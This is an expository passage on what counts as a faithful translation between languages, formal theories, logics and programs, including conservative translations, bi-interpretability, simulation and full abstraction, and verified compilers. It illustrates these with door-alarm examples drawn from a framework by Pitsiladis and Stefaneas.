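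Davidson associates conceptual schemes with languages, so a wholly different scheme would be a language that we could not translate at all. The usual view is that it would count as a language rather than noise because it fits reality or experience, but Davidson argues that a set of sentences that fits all the evidence is simply a true one. A different scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable, which makes sense only if we can understand truth in a language independently of translation. Davidson thinks we can't, because Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth relies on translation. The theory must yield, for each sentence s of the language, a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p translates s into our own language. He treats partly untranslatable schemes separately, with an argument based on the principle of charity.

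Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's framework separates truth from translation, which Davidson thinks cannot be done. Each world assigns true or false to each agent's sentences before anyone has translated them, so "true but untranslatable" at least makes sense in the framework. Someone convinced by Davidson would ask what justifies reading the label t as "true" when we cannot say what the sentence means.

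Davidson's use of Tarski also shows how far the trivial map is from what he means by translation. If that map supplied the translations, δ would arrive at statements such as "C is true if and only if 1 means shut". In w both halves are true, so the statement is true, but it doesn't give the meaning of C. Davidson knew of this difficulty from examples like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green". Part of his eventual answer was that such statements must hold as laws and not just happen to be true. The statement about C fails this test because it is false in v, where the sensor still has two readings but 1 means open. A convergence theorem that gives only the trivial map therefore doesn't support Davidson's much stronger claim about translatability.

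### Points and lines

Unlike the example of the agents at the door, geometry provides competing theories. One can describe a plane by taking points as the basic objects and constructing lines from them, or the reverse. Putnam and Nelson Goodman both used such examples to argue that equally correct theories may disagree about what exists. In "From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity" (2017), Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson identify a precise sense in which the two geometries are equivalent, and argue that this equivalence does not undermine metaphysical realism.

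The translation represents a line by a pair of distinct points, and two pairs represent the same line when all their points lie on one line. In the other direction, a pair of intersecting lines represents a point, and two pairs represent the same point when all their lines pass through it. A small geometry, with four points and a line through every two of them, shows why pairs are necessary. It has six lines, so matching each line to a different point would leave two lines without a point. But it has six pairs of points, one for each line. It also has twelve pairs of intersecting lines, which fall into four groups of three, one group for each point.

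With these representations, a sentence about lines becomes a sentence about points. "Lines a and b meet" becomes "some point is collinear with the two points that stand for a and also with the two that stand for b". The translator doesn't need to know whether a and b meet, because the same recipe works for true and false sentences. It also preserves "and" and "not", and a sentence translated there and back is provably equivalent to the original. Barrett and Halvorson's standard is Morita equivalence. Two theories meet it if adding definitions to each, including definitions of new kinds of object, can turn them into the same theory. If the two geometries are equivalent in this sense, both can be true of the same world, and a realist can explain why both are correct.

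This kind of translation depends on grammar and definitions, which Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's bare strings lack. It may still be possible without a standard formal language. *Found in Translation* (Meadows, 2025) treats theories as equivalent when each can be defined in terms of the other, and aims to extend this idea to theories, especially in physics, that are precise but have no obvious language. Those theories would still need a mathematical structure to which the definitions could apply.

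Such a translation also may not carry over everything in a theory. Freire argues in *On what counts as a translation* that no first-order method fully transfers a theory's ontological commitments, or what the theory takes to exist. In the geometrical case, someone who thinks that lines are basic and points are constructed from them will find every theorem about lines in the point-based theory, but that theory constructs lines from points.

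## Preserving entailment between sentences

The translation between points and lines preserves much more than Pitsiladis and Stefaneas require. Their condition 5 concerns only local entailment, which depends on nothing but truth values in a single world. Logicians usually compare sentences across every case that a theory or a logic allows, and the corresponding relation in the framework is entailment over the specification K. A translation f can respect that relation to three degrees:

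- Preservation: whenever r entails s, f(r) entails f(s).
- Conservativity: r entails s exactly when f(r) entails f(s), so f adds no entailments.
- Equivalence: f is conservative, and every sentence of the target language is equivalent to the translation of some sentence.

In the door example, the map that sends both A ("1 means open") and not-A to B ("1 means shut") preserves entailment over K. It is not conservative, because A does not entail not-A over K, but both translate as B, which entails itself. An agent whose only sentence is C ("the sensor has two readings") can translate C as itself into a language that contains B, not-B and C. This translation is conservative but not an equivalence, because nothing translates as B. The obvious dictionary, which matches A with not-B and not-A with B, is an equivalence.

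The reversed dictionary, which matches A with B and not-A with not-B, is also an equivalence of entailments, since neither sentence in either pair entails the other over K. Even an equivalence of entailments can therefore turn a false sentence into a true one. However, these maps act on strings without grammar, and a translation between languages with grammar has more structure to preserve.

### Interpretation between theories

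In *Undecidable Theories* (1953), Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson introduced interpretation, a way of translating one formal theory into another. A formal theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Its models, the structures in which the axioms hold, correspond to the worlds of K.

*Weak essentially undecidable theories of hereditarily finite multisets* (2026) gives a compact version of the definition. To interpret a theory V in a theory U, we choose a formula of U's language for each predicate of V's, with the same number of variables. We also choose a formula that picks out a domain, which must be non-empty as a theorem of U. The translation keeps "and", "or", "not" and "if" unchanged, but "for every x" becomes "for every x in the domain" and "there is an x" becomes "there is an x in the domain". The result is an interpretation if every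 axiom of V translates to a theorem of U.

For example, let V be about the positive whole numbers and use the symbol ≤. Its axioms are that ≤ is a linear order and that there is a least number. Let U be about the whole numbers from 0 upwards and use the symbol <. Its axioms are that < is a strict linear order, that 0 comes first, and that every number has an immediate successor. We translate "x ≤ y" as "x < y or x = y", and take the domain to be the numbers x with 0 < x. V's axiom that there is a least number,

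∃x ∀y (x ≤ y)

then becomes

∃x (0 < x and ∀y (if 0 < y, then x < y or x = y)).

This is a theorem of U, because the immediate successor of 0 is such an x. V's other axioms also become theorems of U.

Freire explains that if the axioms of V translate to theorems of U, then so do all of V's other theorems, so only the axioms need checking. The translation preserves logical structure, so it turns each step of a proof in V into reasoning available in U. It also turns contradictions into contradictions, so V must be consistent if U is. Freire contrasts this with a map that is only required to send theorems to theorems, which could send every theorem of V to the same theorem of U. Also requiring the map to send negations to negations is enough to prevent an inconsistent theory from translating into a consistent one.

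An interpretation also relates the models of the two theories, but in the opposite direction: every model of U yields a model of V. *Rigid Theories* (2026) explains that a sentence is true in the resulting model exactly when its translation is true in the original one. In the example, we start with the whole numbers, discard 0 and define ≤ from <. The same construction works in every model of U, so the translator does not need to know which sentences are true, as with points and lines.

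Logicians use interpretations to transfer results as well as to compare theories. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the incompleteness theorems for theories of arithmetic. The theorems do not apply immediately to set theory, which has a different language, but a computer-checked interpretation of arithmetic in set theory would extend them to it. The paper therefore describes formalising interpretability itself in a proof assistant as important, and reports no known earlier work that does so.

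An interpretation preserves entailment but need not be conservative. For instance, V's axioms do not settle whether there is a greatest number, but the translation of "there is no greatest number" is a theorem of U. A V-theorist who relied on the translation would come to believe something that V does not support.

### Classical logic in intuitionistic terms

Interpretation keeps the logical words fixed and changes the rest, but some well-known conservative translations change the logical words instead. In intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics, a proof of "A or B" must include a proof of A or a proof of B, and a proof that something exists must include an example. An intuitionist therefore does not accept "P or not-P" as a general law. If P is "this program eventually halts", a classical logician asserts "P or not-P" without investigation, while an intuitionist first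 needs a method for finding out whether the program halts.

Kurt Gödel in 1933 and Gerhard Gentzen in 1936 showed how to translate classical logic into intuitionistic logic. The table uses the version in *On the Limits of Recursive Characterizations in the Refined A-Translation* (2026), where A\* is the translation of A.

| Classical sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| P, where P is atomic | not-not-P |
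| A and B | A\* and B\* |
| if A, then B | if A\*, then B\* |
| for every x, A | for every x, A\* |
| A or B | not (not-A\* and not-B\*) |
| there is an x such that A | not (for every x, not-A\*) |

The sentence not-A abbreviates "if A, then a contradiction", and a contradiction translates as itself, so the translation also leaves negation unchanged. "P or not-P" becomes a sentence of the form "not (X and not-X)", where X is not-not-not-P. Intuitionists accept every sentence of that form, since such a sentence only denies a contradiction.

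The translation preserves entailment because it turns classical proofs into intuitionistic ones. Classical and intuitionistic logic differ only in the step from not-not-A to A, which intuitionistic logic does not allow in general. It does allow the step for every translated sentence, because the translation doubly negates atomic sentences and rewrites sentences without "or" and "there is".

The translation also adds no entailments. Every intuitionistic entailment holds in classical logic too, and in classical logic each sentence is equivalent to its translation. So if A\* entails B\* intuitionistically, A entails B classically. *Unifying Conservation as Translation for General Calculi* (2026) proves more generally that a family of translations adds no entailments as long as the target logic is no stronger than the source. Conservative translations can also be applied in sequence. *Fundamental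 Logic Through the Lens of Modality* (2026) applies the Gödel–Gentzen translation and then another one to embed classical logic in a weaker logic with an added necessity operator.

According to *Translations* (Fernandes, 2017), Gödel concluded that classical logic is, contrary to appearances, contained in intuitionistic logic. This is right about entailment, but the translation changes some of the sentences. "There is an x such that A" becomes a denial that every x fails to satisfy A, which someone can prove without having an example. *A joint logic of problems and propositions* (2025) refines the older double-negation translation so that an existence claim means roughly that no contradiction can come from constructing an x and proving that it has the property. This reading is more natural, but it still doesn't provide an example.

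Whether the meaning has changed depends on who is judging. A classical logician regards a sentence and its translation as equivalent and may see no difference that matters, but an intuitionist can state both sentences and regards the translation as weaker.

### Nearly every logic translates into classical logic

Conservativity excludes the crudest trivial translations. A map that sends every sentence to one tautology makes every sentence entail every other, so it is conservative only if the original sentences already entailed one another. Jeřábek (2011), in *The ubiquity of conservative translations*, showed that conservativity excludes little else. He proved that any logic with countably many sentences, in which every entailment depends on finitely many premises, has a conservative translation into classical propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" without quantifiers. Even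 first-order logic, with its predicates and quantifiers, has such a translation.

The proof translates the sentences one at a time. List them as α₀, α₁, α₂ and so on, and give each sentence αₙ a propositional variable pₙ of its own. If no sentence entailed any other, pₙ could serve as the translation of αₙ. Otherwise, two adjustments make pₙ fit the sentences earlier in the list:

1. If some earlier sentences together entail αₙ, its translation must be true whenever theirs are. So we replace pₙ with "pₙ or (the conjunction of their translations)", with one such alternative for each set of earlier sentences that entails αₙ.
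2. If αₙ, perhaps together with some earlier sentences, entails an earlier sentence αₖ, its translation must not be true when theirs are true and αₖ's is false. So we add "and (if their translations are true, so is αₖ's)".

Suppose the list begins with "Rex is a dog", "Rex is an animal" and "Rex is a poodle". The translations are:

- "Rex is a dog": p₀
- "Rex is an animal": p₁ or p₀
- "Rex is a poodle": p₂ and p₀

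The poodle sentence entails the dog sentence, which entails the animal sentence, and none of these entailments holds in reverse. The translations have the same pattern of entailment.

The method never adds an entailment. Suppose that some premises do not entail a conclusion, and let pₙ be true exactly when the premises entail αₙ. The two adjustments then give every translation the same truth value as its variable. The translated premises are therefore true and the translated conclusion is false, so the translated premises don't entail it either.

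This translation has nothing to do with what the sentences mean. If the poodle sentence had come first in the list, its translation would have been p₀, and the dog sentence would have become "p₁ or p₀". The translator also has to know which sentences entail which before translating any of them, just as the trivial translation between mature agents requires knowing which sentences are true. No algorithm can compute the translation if entailment in the original logic is undecidable. Even when entailment is decidable, Jeřábek's bound on the length of a translated sentence is doubly exponential in the length of the original.

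Jeřábek extended the result to many other target logics, including intuitionistic, modal, fuzzy and relevant logics, so almost any two logics in common use translate conservatively into each other. One of the few exceptions is that classical logic has no conservative translation into LP, the "logic of paradox", in which a sentence can be both true and false. In LP, each conclusion has a fixed number n such that whenever some premises entail it, n or fewer of them already do. Classical contradictions have no such limit, because for every n, the sentences p₁, ..., pₙ and "not all of p₁, ..., pₙ are true" contradict one another, but any n of these n + 1 sentences are consistent. Jeřábek concludes that we can learn nothing useful about how two logics are related from the mere existence of a conservative translation.

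### What logical structure adds and what it costs

Requiring different sentences to have different translations does not help. Jeřábek's map already meets this requirement, as Fernandes points out, and some reasonable translations do not. For example, a translation that removes "or" from a language would naturally turn "A or B" into "not (not-A and not-B)" and leave "not (not-A and not-B)" unchanged, so both sentences would have the same translation.

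A better remedy is to require a translation to be compositional, meaning that it uses one fixed pattern for each connective. The table for the Gödel–Gentzen translation lists these patterns. Jeřábek's translation is not compositional, because how it translates "A and B" depends on where that sentence comes in the list of sentences.

Requiring a translation to be compositional makes its existence informative again. An algorithm can carry out a compositional translation by applying its finite list of patterns, and another algorithm can check whether a propositional sentence is valid. If first-order logic had a conservative, compositional translation into propositional logic, the two algorithms together would decide which first-order sentences are valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so no conservative translation of first-order logic into propositional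 logic is compositional.

Requiring a translation to be compositional also excludes subtler tricks. Fernandes discusses a logic in which "if p, then q" is true only when p and q are related in subject matter. One can translate this conditional into classical logic as "not (p and not-q), and d", where d is a new variable that stands for the claim that p and q are related. Each pair of sentences gets its own variable. This preserves truth if we make each variable true exactly when its pair is related, but it does not give classical logic a conditional that is sensitive to subject matter. The translation is not compositional, because "if p, then q" and "if r, then s" need different variables and so cannot be translated by the same pattern.

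Requiring compositionality can exclude translations that logicians accept. Fernandes notes that some standard examples translate several connectives together instead of one at a time, and so looks for a weaker condition. Which translations are excluded also depends on how compositionality is defined. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) uses a stricter definition that excludes the Gödel–Gentzen translation and its close relatives, although they preserve and reflect validity.

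Freire similarly objects that interpretation requires each predicate to have the same translation wherever it occurs, and the quantifiers always to range over the same domain. Freire argues that it would not be strange to translate "is a member of" one way for sets of one kind and another way for sets of another kind. Translators of natural languages adjust to context all the time. Freire proposes relaxing both requirements while keeping two consequences of interpretation: acceptable axioms must still lead to acceptable theorems, and a contradiction in translation must still reveal a contradiction in the target theory. Freire leaves open in that paper which methods other than interpretation would qualify.

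### Conservative translations in both directions

Even under the restrictions, two theories can have conservative, structure-preserving translations in both directions without being equivalent. *Mutual Translatability, Equivalence, and the Structure of Theories* (Barrett and Halvorson, 2022) gives a simple example.

Both theories have the axiom that exactly one thing exists. T₁ has predicates p₀, p₁, p₂, ... and no further axioms, so the thing may have any combination of these properties. T₂ has predicates q₀, q₁, q₂, ... and further axioms that if the thing is q₀, it is also q₁, q₂ and all the rest. Barrett and Halvorson compare q₀ to a light switch that turns on all the other predicates.

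One translation of T₁ into T₂ replaces each pᵢ with qᵢ₊₁. It never uses the switch q₀, and the other qᵢ can take any combination of truth values when q₀ is false, so the translation adds no entailments. A translation of T₂ into T₁ replaces each qᵢ with "p₀ or pᵢ". This turns q₀ into "p₀ or p₀", which is equivalent to p₀, and turns the axiom "if q₀, then qᵢ" into "if p₀, then p₀ or pᵢ", which is a logical truth. This translation is also conservative, because every combination of truth values that T₂ allows for the qᵢ comes from some combination for the pᵢ.

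The theories are nevertheless not equivalent. In T₂, the sentence "the thing is q₀" settles every other question, so no consistent sentence is strictly stronger. If T₁ were equivalent to T₂, it would have a matching sentence φ. But φ is finite, so some predicate pᵢ does not occur in it, and "φ, and the thing is pᵢ" is consistent and strictly stronger than φ. The theories also fail the looser standard of Morita equivalence, which the two geometries meet.

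This difference would affect whether Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's agents can be mature. Suppose an agent uses all the sentences of T₂, and K consists of the models of T₂. In a world where the thing is q₀, the agent can state the whole truth in one hypothesis, so it can be mature. If the agent uses the sentences of T₁ and K consists of the models of T₁, no single hypothesis can state the whole truth, so the agent can't be mature in any world. Conservative translations in both directions therefore do not preserve the possibility of maturity.

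The Cantor–Bernstein theorem guarantees a one-to-one correspondence between two sets if each has a one-to-one map into the other. Theories have no such guarantee. Barrett and Halvorson also give translations in both directions that reach every sentence of the target theory, up to equivalence. One of them replaces each pᵢ with qᵢ. It is not conservative, because "if q₀, then q₁" is a theorem of T₂ but "if p₀, then p₁" is not a theorem of T₁. An equivalence needs a single translation that is both conservative and able to reach every sentence, and these theories have none. The problem can recur under stricter demands. *Definiteness properties of first-order schemes* (2025) notes that two schemes (systems of axioms) can each be recovered after translation into the other and back without being equivalent in the paper's sense, if the two round trips use different pairs of translations.

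### Equivalence and sameness of meaning

When two theories share no vocabulary, a translation that is conservative and reaches every sentence makes them definitionally equivalent, meaning that each can define the other's vocabulary so that the two enlarged theories have the same consequences. *Loose Inductive Set Theories* (2026) gives an example in which one theory has the axiom that everything bears the relation R to itself, and the other has the axiom that nothing does. Both theories use the symbol R, so one of the relations has to be renamed before the example fits the condition of no shared vocabulary. The translation from the first theory to the second replaces "x bears R to y" with "x bears R to y or x = y", and the translation back replaces it with "x bears R to y and x ≠ y". In a diagram of arrows between points, the first definition adds a loop from each point to itself, and the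 second removes these loops.

Translating a model between definitionally equivalent theories and back returns the original model. Bi-interpretability is weaker because the round trip may return a copy, as long as the theory can define the correspondence between the original and the copy. *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-interpretability Apart* (Chen and Meadows, 2025) gives an example of two theories that are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent. The first has the axioms that there are infinitely many objects, and the second adds a name, c, for one of them. To get from a model with c to one without, we discard the named object. To get back, we add an object using triples (x, y, z) of existing objects. A triple with y = z stands for the old object x, and all the triples with y ≠ z together stand for one new object, which we name c. The theories are not definitionally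 equivalent because that would require keeping the original objects and defining one of them as c, but identity alone cannot distinguish one object from another.

The distinction between bi-interpretability and definitional equivalence also affects theories that mathematicians use. Second-order arithmetic, which concerns numbers and sets of numbers, is bi-interpretable with a set theory in which every set is countable. Enayat and Łełyk proved in 2024 that the two are not definitionally equivalent, using a strong assumption about infinite sets that Chen and Meadows later removed. Friedman and Visser (2025) prove in *When Bi-interpretability implies Synonymy* that, for a wide class of foundational theories, bi-interpretability implies definitional equivalence if the translations translate identity as identity.

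None of these standards settles whether two people mean the same thing. Suppose one theorist holds that everyone trusts themselves, and another holds that nobody does. If they mean the same by "trusts" and there are any people at all, they contradict each other. Yet their theories are definitionally equivalent, because each can reinterpret the other's word by adding or removing self-trust. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) notes that Glymour proposed his formal criterion of theoretical equivalence only as a necessary condition, and this example supports that restriction.

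Some theories leave less room for such reinterpretation. A theory is tight if no two different extensions of it in the same language are bi-interpretable. Albert Visser proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is tight. If an agent adds a false axiom to Peano arithmetic, the resulting theory is therefore not bi-interpretable with the true one, although a one-way interpretation may still exist.

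Preservation of meaning is easier to test when two languages have the same models. *Convex Team Logics* (2025) counts a translation as meaning-preserving if each sentence is equivalent to its translation, which we can check by comparing the models in which each is true. As Fernandes observes, we lose this shared basis for comparison when the models differ. We then have to match the models as well as the sentences, and a badly chosen match can make almost any translation look successful.

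Freire argues that the difficulty is more general. To assert that a map translates one theory into another, we need a third theory in which to describe both, and whether the map counts as a translation can depend on which third theory we choose. Freire accepts that there can still be good reasons to prefer one method of translation to another, and an interpretation does better than a map that only sends truths to truths.

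The philosopher Stewart Shapiro instead defends the view that "same meaning" depends on context, including the purposes of a conversation. This fits the dispute about trust quite well. Someone who wants to know only which people trust which others can treat the two theories as the same, because the definitions used to translate between them don't change those facts. This doesn't work for finding out whether people trust themselves, because the translation does change that.

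## Preserving simulation between programs

Programs are easier to compare than theories in one way, because we can run them and see what they do. Pitsiladis and Stefaneas assume only that simulation is a preorder with the meaningless programs at the bottom. Even a relation in which every program simulates every other would qualify, so what simulation guarantees depends on which relation we choose. They cite the step-by-step relation that Robin Milner introduced in 1971 and that Angius and Primiero use in *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts* (2018) to define copies of programs.

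### Matching programs step by step

We can draw a program's possible runs as a transition system, which is a set of states, some of them initial, with labelled steps between them. A program Q simulates a program P if we can pair states of P with states of Q in such a way that:

- Each initial state of P has an initial state of Q as a partner.
- Whenever a state of P can take a step, each of its partners can take a step with the same label, and the two steps can lead to states that are again partners.

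Angius and Primiero's formal definition compares labels on states instead of labels on steps, but the idea is the same. One of their examples, adapted to alarms, has two programs, L and R. L sounds the alarm and, at the same moment, chooses whether to text the owner or call a guard next. R sounds the alarm first and chooses afterwards. The following pairs show that R simulates L.

| Partners | What L can do next | How R matches it |
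|---|---|---|
| l₀ and r₀ | sound, moving to l₁ or l₂ | sound, moving to r₁ |
| l₁ and r₁ | text, moving to l₃ | text, moving to r₂ |
| l₂ and r₁ | call, moving to l₄ | call, moving to r₃ |
| l₃ and r₂ | nothing | no match needed |
| l₄ and r₃ | nothing | no match needed |

L does not simulate R. After sounding the alarm, R can still either text or call, but L is then in l₁, where it can't call, or in l₂, where it can't text. Yet both programs produce the same two sequences of actions. Simulation therefore depends on when a program makes its choices as well as on which sequences of actions it can produce.

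Bisimulation is stricter because it requires a single pairing under which each step of P has a match in Q and each step of Q has a match in P. Angius and Primiero call Q an exact copy of P if the two are bisimilar, and an inexact copy if Q simulates P.

Two programs can simulate each other without being bisimilar, although Pitsiladis and Stefaneas describe their symbol for mutual simulation as alluding to bisimulation. In a standard example, program P sounds the alarm and then texts the owner. Program Q does the same, except that it sometimes crashes as it sounds the alarm. After sounding it, Q is either in a live state, where it can text the owner, or in a dead state, where it can do nothing.

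Q simulates P because P's state after sounding can be paired with Q's live state. P also simulates Q because P's state after sounding can be paired with both Q's live state and its dead state, which takes no steps that P would have to match. But no single pairing works in both directions. If Q sounds and crashes, P can only match this by sounding, and then P can text while Q can't. Mutual simulation therefore treats an alarm that may crash as equivalent to one that never does.

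### Safety and liveness

A safety property holds if nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. More precisely, a run that violates a safety property does so within finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. For a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. "The program never texts before it sounds" is a safety property, and "the program eventually texts" is a liveness property.

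If a program Q is safe and simulates a program P, then P is safe too. Anything bad that P can do happens after finitely many steps, and Q can match those steps one at a time, so Q can do it as well.

Liveness need not pass in the same way. In the crash example, P simulates Q and always texts the owner, but Q may stop before doing so. This seems to conflict with Angius and Primiero's *Copying Safety and Liveness Properties of Computational Artefacts* (2022), which proves that if one program is an inexact copy of another, the original has every safety and liveness property of the copy.

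The difference comes from how we treat stopping. Angius and Primiero consider complete runs, which either continue forever or end in a state marked as final, and their proof requires each complete run of the original to match a complete run of the copy. If Q's dead state counts as final, the run in which Q crashes is complete, but P's matching run is incomplete. We can avoid the problem by having a stopped program take visible "idle" steps forever. Q's dead state can then idle while P's state after sounding cannot, so P no longer simulates Q and the pair is no longer a counterexample.

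In their 2018 paper, Angius and Primiero instead linked liveness to what a program does on at least one run. Such properties pass in the opposite direction, so if P can text the owner on some run, every program that simulates P can too. Likewise, if P can violate a safety property, so can every inexact copy of P.

An inexact copy can also lose a property of the original, because it may have additional runs. Angius and Primiero give the example of microwave oven software, which must never emit microwaves while the oven is on and its door is open. Their copy adds a step that lets someone open the door while the oven is on but not cooking. The oven then shows an error and emits nothing, so the copy keeps this property. If the added step instead let someone open the door during cooking without turning off the microwaves, the copy would still simulate the original but would lose the property,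 making the oven dangerous. Only an exact copy is certain to keep all the original's safety and liveness properties.

### What the condition on current programs guarantees

Condition 4 requires δ's current program to simulate the translation of γ's program. If simulation means matching steps, δ's program can do whatever the translated program can do, so the translated program never does anything that δ's program never does. For example, if δ has checked that its own alarm never sounds while the door is shut, it can conclude the same about the translation of γ's alarm without a separate check.

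Someone who trusts γ's program but receives δ's would want a guarantee in the opposite direction, which condition 4 doesn't provide. Suppose γ runs x₀ at the door, which sounds exactly when the door is open, and the obvious dictionary translates x₀ as y₀. Suppose δ runs y\*, which may sound or stay silent at each reading. Condition 4 holds because y\* simulates y₀, but y\* may stay silent while a burglar comes in. Neither the translation nor γ's careful testing of x₀ rules this out.

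Even the guarantees that condition 4 does give are about the translation of γ's program, not the program itself. When the two agents disagree, the repaired map translates γ's faulty alarm x₁ as the working alarm y₀, so we learn nothing about x₁ from knowing that y₀ is safe. To draw a conclusion about γ's own program, we would need a reason to think that a program and its translation behave alike, and none of the conditions gives one.

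### Trivial maps that preserve a program relation

Condition 6, which requires the translation to preserve simulation, does not supply such a reason. The trivial translation between mature agents preserves simulation even though it maps almost every working program to the same program. The natural remedy is to require the translation to preserve differences between programs too.

In the study of programming languages, the usual version of this requirement is full abstraction. We choose an equivalence between programs in each language, and a map f is fully abstract if, for all source programs P and Q:

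P is equivalent to Q exactly when f(P) is equivalent to f(Q).

If equivalence means mutual simulation, the trivial translation fails this test because it gives x₀ and x₁ the same translation although they are not equivalent. The program part of the reversed dictionary passes, even though it swaps the working alarm with the faulty one.

Gorla and Nestmann (2014), in *Full abstraction for expressiveness*, examined what it does and does not mean for a translation to be fully abstract. Joachim Parrow's short paper "General Conditions for Full Abstraction" (2016) then showed how little it may mean. If we fix both equivalences, a fully abstract map almost always exists. If we fix the map and one of the equivalences, we can almost always find a suitable equivalence for the other language. The exceptions are easy to work out:

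- For two fixed equivalences, a fully abstract map exists exactly when the source language has no more equivalence classes than the target language. We assign a different target class to each source class, and send every program to some member of the class assigned to it.
- For a fixed map f and a fixed target equivalence, a suitable source equivalence always exists. We simply count P and Q as equivalent when f(P) and f(Q) are.
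- For a fixed map f and a fixed source equivalence, a suitable target equivalence exists exactly when f never sends two inequivalent programs to the same program.

A programming language has at most countably many programs, so a fully abstract map exists into any language with infinitely many inequivalent programs.

Full abstraction concerns equivalence, whereas simulation has a direction, so preserving simulation exactly is more demanding, but only slightly. Suppose that γ has finitely many programs, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the ones that the blank file does not simulate. We can translate each program p of γ as a program that picks a number from a list and prints it, where the list contains every n for which p simulates pₙ. If the list is empty, the translation is the blank file.

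At the door, x₀ becomes a program that prints 1, x₁ becomes one that prints 2, and x\* becomes one that may print 1, 2 or 3. In general, q simulates p exactly when the translation of q simulates the translation of p:

1. If q simulates p, then q also simulates every program that p simulates, by transitivity. So q's list contains everything on p's list, and q's translation simulates p's.
2. If q's translation simulates p's, then q's list contains everything on p's list. Suppose p is the program numbered n. It simulates itself, so n is on its list and therefore on q's, which means that q simulates p. If p has no number, the blank file simulates it, and so does q.

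The translated programs simulate one another in the same pattern as the originals, but none of them is an alarm. Jeřábek's translations between logics similarly preserve which sentences entail which, regardless of what the sentences mean.

Researchers who compare process calculi, small languages for describing programs that communicate, have long known about this kind of problem. *Analysing and Comparing Encodability Criteria* (2015) notes that some full abstraction results hold for nearly all translations. According to *Comparing Process Calculi Using Encodings* (2019), researchers often combine full abstraction with operational correspondence, which relates the steps of each program to the steps of its translation. *A Theory of Encodings and Expressiveness* (2018) argues that full abstraction is meaningful only with well-chosen equivalences and a further requirement such as compositionality.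 It also uses a different criterion, validity, which requires each program to be equivalent to its translation.

Validity rules out the programs that print numbers if the chosen equivalence distinguishes printing from sounding an alarm. But validity requires a single equivalence that covers both languages, and Pitsiladis and Stefaneas's framework doesn't have one.

Full abstraction can also rule out translations that researchers accept. *Stronger Validity Criteria for Encoding Synchrony* (2025) discusses two well-known translations from a language where a sender waits for its message to be received into one where it does not wait. In the first language, sending the same message twice in parallel is equivalent to sending it twice in sequence, but the translations of these two programs are not equivalent under the usual equivalences. If the equivalences are instead chosen to fit the translations,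 full abstraction follows from the validity of the translations. Whether a translation is fully abstract may therefore depend more on the equivalences than on the translation.

### Encodings and computational power

Another way to exclude trivial maps is to require a translated program to give the right answers. The two languages may represent data differently, so we allow an encoding ρ, which must give different codes to different pieces of data. Boker and Dershowitz (2005), in *Comparing Computational Power*, use this idea to compare whole models of computation. They treat a model as the set of functions that it computes, and ignore how it computes them. A model A simulates a model B under ρ if, for every function g in B, some function f in A satisfies

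f(ρ(x)) = ρ(g(x)) for every x.

A translated program f simulates the original program g if encoding the input and applying f gives the same result as applying g and encoding the output. A translation that mapped every function to the same one would fail, because decoding the output has to recover the right answer. Even so, a suitable encoding can make a model of computation seem stronger than it is.

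Boker and Dershowitz's example uses the recursive functions, which are the functions on whole numbers that a program can compute for every input. It encodes each number n as 2n and turns each recursive function g into a function that sends 2n to 2g(n) and leaves odd numbers unchanged. For instance, the function that adds 1 becomes one that adds 2 to even numbers. The resulting functions, which we can call the even functions, are only some of the recursive functions, since each leaves odd numbers unchanged, but they simulate all the recursive functions under the encoding.

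Researchers had commonly counted one computational model as strictly stronger than another if it contained all the other's functions and more, and as at least as strong as any model it could simulate. The recursive functions strictly contain the even functions, so the first standard makes the recursive functions strictly stronger. But the even functions can simulate the recursive functions, so the second standard makes the even functions at least as strong. Together, the standards imply that the even functions are strictly stronger than themselves. Boker and Dershowitz therefore count A as strictly stronger than B only if A can simulate B under some encoding and B cannot simulate A under any encoding.

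Boker and Dershowitz show that a model can simulate a strictly larger one even when the encoding is a permutation, which rearranges the data, and not only when it leaves some data unused, as doubling does by using only the even numbers. They call a permutation narrow if there is a fixed number k such that applying it k times returns every piece of data to its original place. They prove that an encoding ρ from a domain to itself allows some model to simulate a strictly larger one exactly when ρ is not a narrow permutation. Their printed statement mentions only permutations that are not narrow, but the proof also covers encodings that are not permutations, such as doubling.

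Narrow permutations are harmless because they never let a model simulate a strictly larger one. Suppose A is contained in B and simulates it under such a permutation. Each function g in B corresponds to a function f₁ in A. Since f₁ is also in B, it corresponds to another function f₂ in A, and so on. After some number k of rounds, the permutations cancel out and fₖ is g itself. So g was already in A, and the two models are the same.

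The most familiar models do not have this problem. Boker and Dershowitz prove that the primitive recursive functions, roughly those computable using only loops whose length is fixed in advance, cannot simulate all the recursive functions under any encoding. They also prove that the recursive functions cannot simulate any model that strictly contains them. Both proofs rely on the function that adds 1. Its translation takes the code of n to the code of n + 1, so we can compute the code of any number by applying the translated function repeatedly to the code of 0. The encoding must therefore be computable, and it can't add computing power that the model lacks.

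This protection disappears if a model computes only yes-or-no answers and so has no function that adds 1. *Regularity Preserving but not Reflecting Encodings* (2015) shows that finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory, can then match Turing machines under a suitable one-to-one recoding of the questions. The recoding does the difficult computation in advance, as in the trivial translation between mature agents.

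Encodings can also make a false theory look true. In the door example, suppose the encoding swaps the readings 0 and 1 but leaves the responses "sound" and "silent" unchanged. The faulty alarm x₁, which sounds at 1, then corresponds exactly to the working alarm y₀, which sounds at 0. This encoding is a narrow permutation, so it is harmless for comparing computational power. But both agents get the same readings from the same sensor, so to compare their alarms we must use the sensor to fix the encoding before we look for a translation.

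### What verified compilers preserve

A verified compiler has a proof, usually one that a computer can check, that it translates programs correctly. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) states the basic definition of correctness in terms of traces, which are sequences of events such as inputs and outputs. A compiler is correct if the source program can produce every trace that the compiled program can.

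This goes in the opposite direction to condition 4. A compiled program may have fewer behaviours than its source, for instance because the compiler made a choice the source left open, but it must not have new ones. Basic correctness is equivalent to preserving every trace property, that is, every property that holds of a program when all its traces belong to some permitted set. A programmer can therefore verify such a property of the source and rely on it after compilation.

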